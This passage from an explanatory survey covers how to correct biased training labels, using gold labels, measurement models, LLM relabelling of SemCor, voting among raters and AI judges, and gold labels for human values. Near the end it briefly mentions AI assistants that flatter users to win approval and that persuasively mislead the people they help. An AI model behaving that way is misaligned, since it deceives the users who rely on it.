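Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, use the same idea to study how roads affect forests. Models that estimate forest cover from satellite images tend to overestimate it on steep slopes. If builders avoid steep ground, roads will seem to reduce forest cover even where they have no effect. The remedy is to use places with gold labels to measure how much the model's error differs between places with and without roads, then subtract that difference from the apparent effect. This works only if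 the gold-labelled places are representative. Labels from only flat, accessible places would miss the error on slopes.

Sanford and colleagues also build the correction into training. A second model tries to guess from the first model's errors whether there is a road, and the first model is penalized when the guess is right. In their tests, estimates from a model trained this way recovered the true effect. If the penalty is too strong, though, the model can avoid it by making random errors, since, as they point out, even coin-flip predictions would pass the test.

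Gold labels can also help in choosing between flawed sources of training labels (supervisors). For the simple student models that Li and Cai analyse, the number of gold labels needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends mainly on how many supervisors there are, and hardly at all on how complex the student is.

### Modelling the measurement process

When gold labels are scarce, knowing how the errors arise can partly replace them. A *measurement model* expresses this knowledge as a formula for how the measurement process turns the quantity into a label. ChromBPNet learned its measurement model from a control experiment, but such a model can also come from published research.

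*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses diabetes as an example. By one estimate, 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes don't know they have it, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses therefore underestimates the risk for both groups, and more so for uninsured people.

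A simple correction divides the predicted chance of a diagnosis by the share of diabetes cases that doctors find. If the model gives an uninsured person a 10% chance of having a diagnosis, the chance of having diabetes is about 0.10 / 0.71 = 14%. For an insured person with the same prediction, it is about 0.10 / 0.84 = 12%.

This treats every case in a group as equally easy to miss. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead assume that each person has a hidden disease severity and that doctors diagnose the disease once severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. They tested the model on survey data that included blood sugar measurements, which reveal undiagnosed cases. Its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on true disease status, while ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

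The thresholds came from earlier research on undiagnosed diabetes, because they couldn't be worked out from the diagnoses alone. The model also assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it. Similar research isn't possible for other quantities, such as the true crime rate, which nobody can observe. Arrests depend on both that rate and how heavily the police patrol an area. In such cases, Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions to see how much the predictions change, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

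Crude measurements can help correct a biased one if the bias doesn't affect them. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies reports of losses from natural disasters, which vary with each county's ability to collect data. The method estimates how severe each event was from sensor readings, which are independent of those reports. It then compares the reported losses of places that suffered similar events and treats a consistent difference as reporting bias. If the sensors miss something that affects the real damage, such as how well people built their houses, the method will mistake a real difference for a bias.

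### Relabelling the training data

Replacing the bad labels and training again is a more direct remedy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tests this remedy on the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a financial institution. The best specialised systems had stayed at around 79% to 83% on the standard test for years.

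Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to relabel all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor, the usual training set, for $866. Its labels differed from the originals 21% of the time. They then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, changing only the labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on the standard test and on a version whose labels other researchers corrected in 2022.

| System | Standard test, old training labels | Standard test, new training labels | Corrected test, old training labels | Corrected test, new training labels |
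|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |

People had labelled both tests before GPT-5.5 existed. If the systems had only learned GPT-5.5's labelling patterns, their scores on these tests should have fallen. Labels from Gemma 4, an open model from a different developer, produced similar gains.

SemCor's annotators seem to have chosen the first sense in the dictionary too readily, and the old systems apparently inherited this error. On the two tests, the systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels improved by 12 to 18 percentage points on words used in some other sense, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in the first sense.

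The test labels contained errors too. Professional lexicographers reviewed the most doubtful labels in the corrected test and changed 211 of them. In about 190 of these cases, GPT-5.5 had already given the lexicographers' answer but had been marked wrong. The changes raised GPT-5.5's score from 91.8% to 95.6%, but ConSeC's only from 84.2% to 84.9%. A panel built around GPT-5.5 had selected the labels for review, which might have favoured it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points.

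Relabelling with a model replaces the annotators' errors with the model's, so it helps only if the model's errors are smaller or less regular. Philippov and colleagues could check this because they had tests that people had labelled independently. They acknowledge that leading AI models may still share biases that these checks would miss. Even the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hardest words (0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and some of those words may have no single right answer.

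### Why more raters may not help

The usual defence against bad labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer, which works well against random mistakes. Suppose raters judge each question independently of one another, and each is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions. Suppose also that one question in five contains a trap, such as a convincing but invented detail, and that each rater is right only 20% of the time on those.

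| Who decides | Right on ordinary questions | Right on trap questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 90% | 20% | 76.0% |
| Majority of 5 | 99% | 6% | 80.5% |
| Majority of 101 | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Voting improves labels on questions most raters get right and worsens them on questions most get wrong. Going from five raters to 101 slightly lowers overall accuracy. It also hides the errors from anyone who sees only the final labels, because where most raters are wrong, the majority of 101 gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas a single rater's labels would be inconsistent. Keeping the individual votes preserves the minority's evidence that something may be wrong, which is partly why Philippov and colleagues publish every lexicographer's choice.

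AI judges have the same problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, had three models score the same answers. The scores varied two to four times as much between judges as they did over ten runs of one judge. Rerunning a judge therefore removes only the smaller source of error. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that in its default set-up, fixed differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores.

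Using several judges reduces the errors peculiar to each one, but not the errors they share, so a small panel with different blind spots can be more useful than a large panel with the same one.

### Gold labels for human values

Collecting gold labels for values requires first deciding what counts as an error. Campbell and Fiske note that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of one psychologist's questionnaire but is what another wants to study. Similarly, whether a rater's preference for reassuring answers is a bias depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has.

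One candidate for a gold label is the rater's own judgement after more time, better information and a chance to hear objections. This should remove mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, and raters can say whether they endorse the change. But raters may keep the same blind spots after thinking for longer, and reflection can change their values as well as clarify them. If a rater's view shifts after a week and shifts back after a month, it isn't obvious which view to treat as correct.

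Labels based on later outcomes depend less on first impressions than immediate ratings do. A company could ask users a month later whether they were glad they had followed a chatbot's advice, which should catch some of the flattery that wins a thumbs-up on the day. However, outcomes are slow to arrive, and they come too late to help with a decision that can't be undone. They also have many other causes, and someone still has to judge whether they were good. The records can be biased too, as when arrests are used to measure crime or medical costs are used to measure the need for care.

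Expert panels can settle many factual questions, such as whether medical advice is safe. But their members may share errors from their training, and medical knowledge doesn't give a doctor authority over how a patient should weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Whoever chooses the panel may largely determine its answer. Experts may also be more reliable on broad questions than on fine ones. The lexicographers agreed more once Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings. Similarly, a panel might agree that an answer is dangerous but not on which of two good answers is better, and reward models learn largely from comparisons between good answers.

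AI could help people judge work that is too long or technical to check alone. An assistant might find errors in an answer, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But the assistant may have learned habits from earlier raters, and a persuasive one can mislead the people it is helping.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes teaching a model what evaluators of varying quality would approve. In use, the model aims for what an ideal evaluator would approve, based on whatever it has already learned about such an evaluator. This requires it to go beyond the best evaluator from training, and nobody has labels to check whether it has moved towards better judgement or towards a more demanding evaluator with the same blind spots.

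These candidates fail in different ways, so developers could treat them as separate methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. If users regret following a kind of advice, experts criticise it and the raters reject it on reflection, then the raters' original approval was probably a mistake. This check is weaker than comparing a crystal structure with NMR signals because these methods all rely on human judgement at some point. Developers therefore couldn't use them to distinguish a bias shared by nearly everyone from a widely held value.
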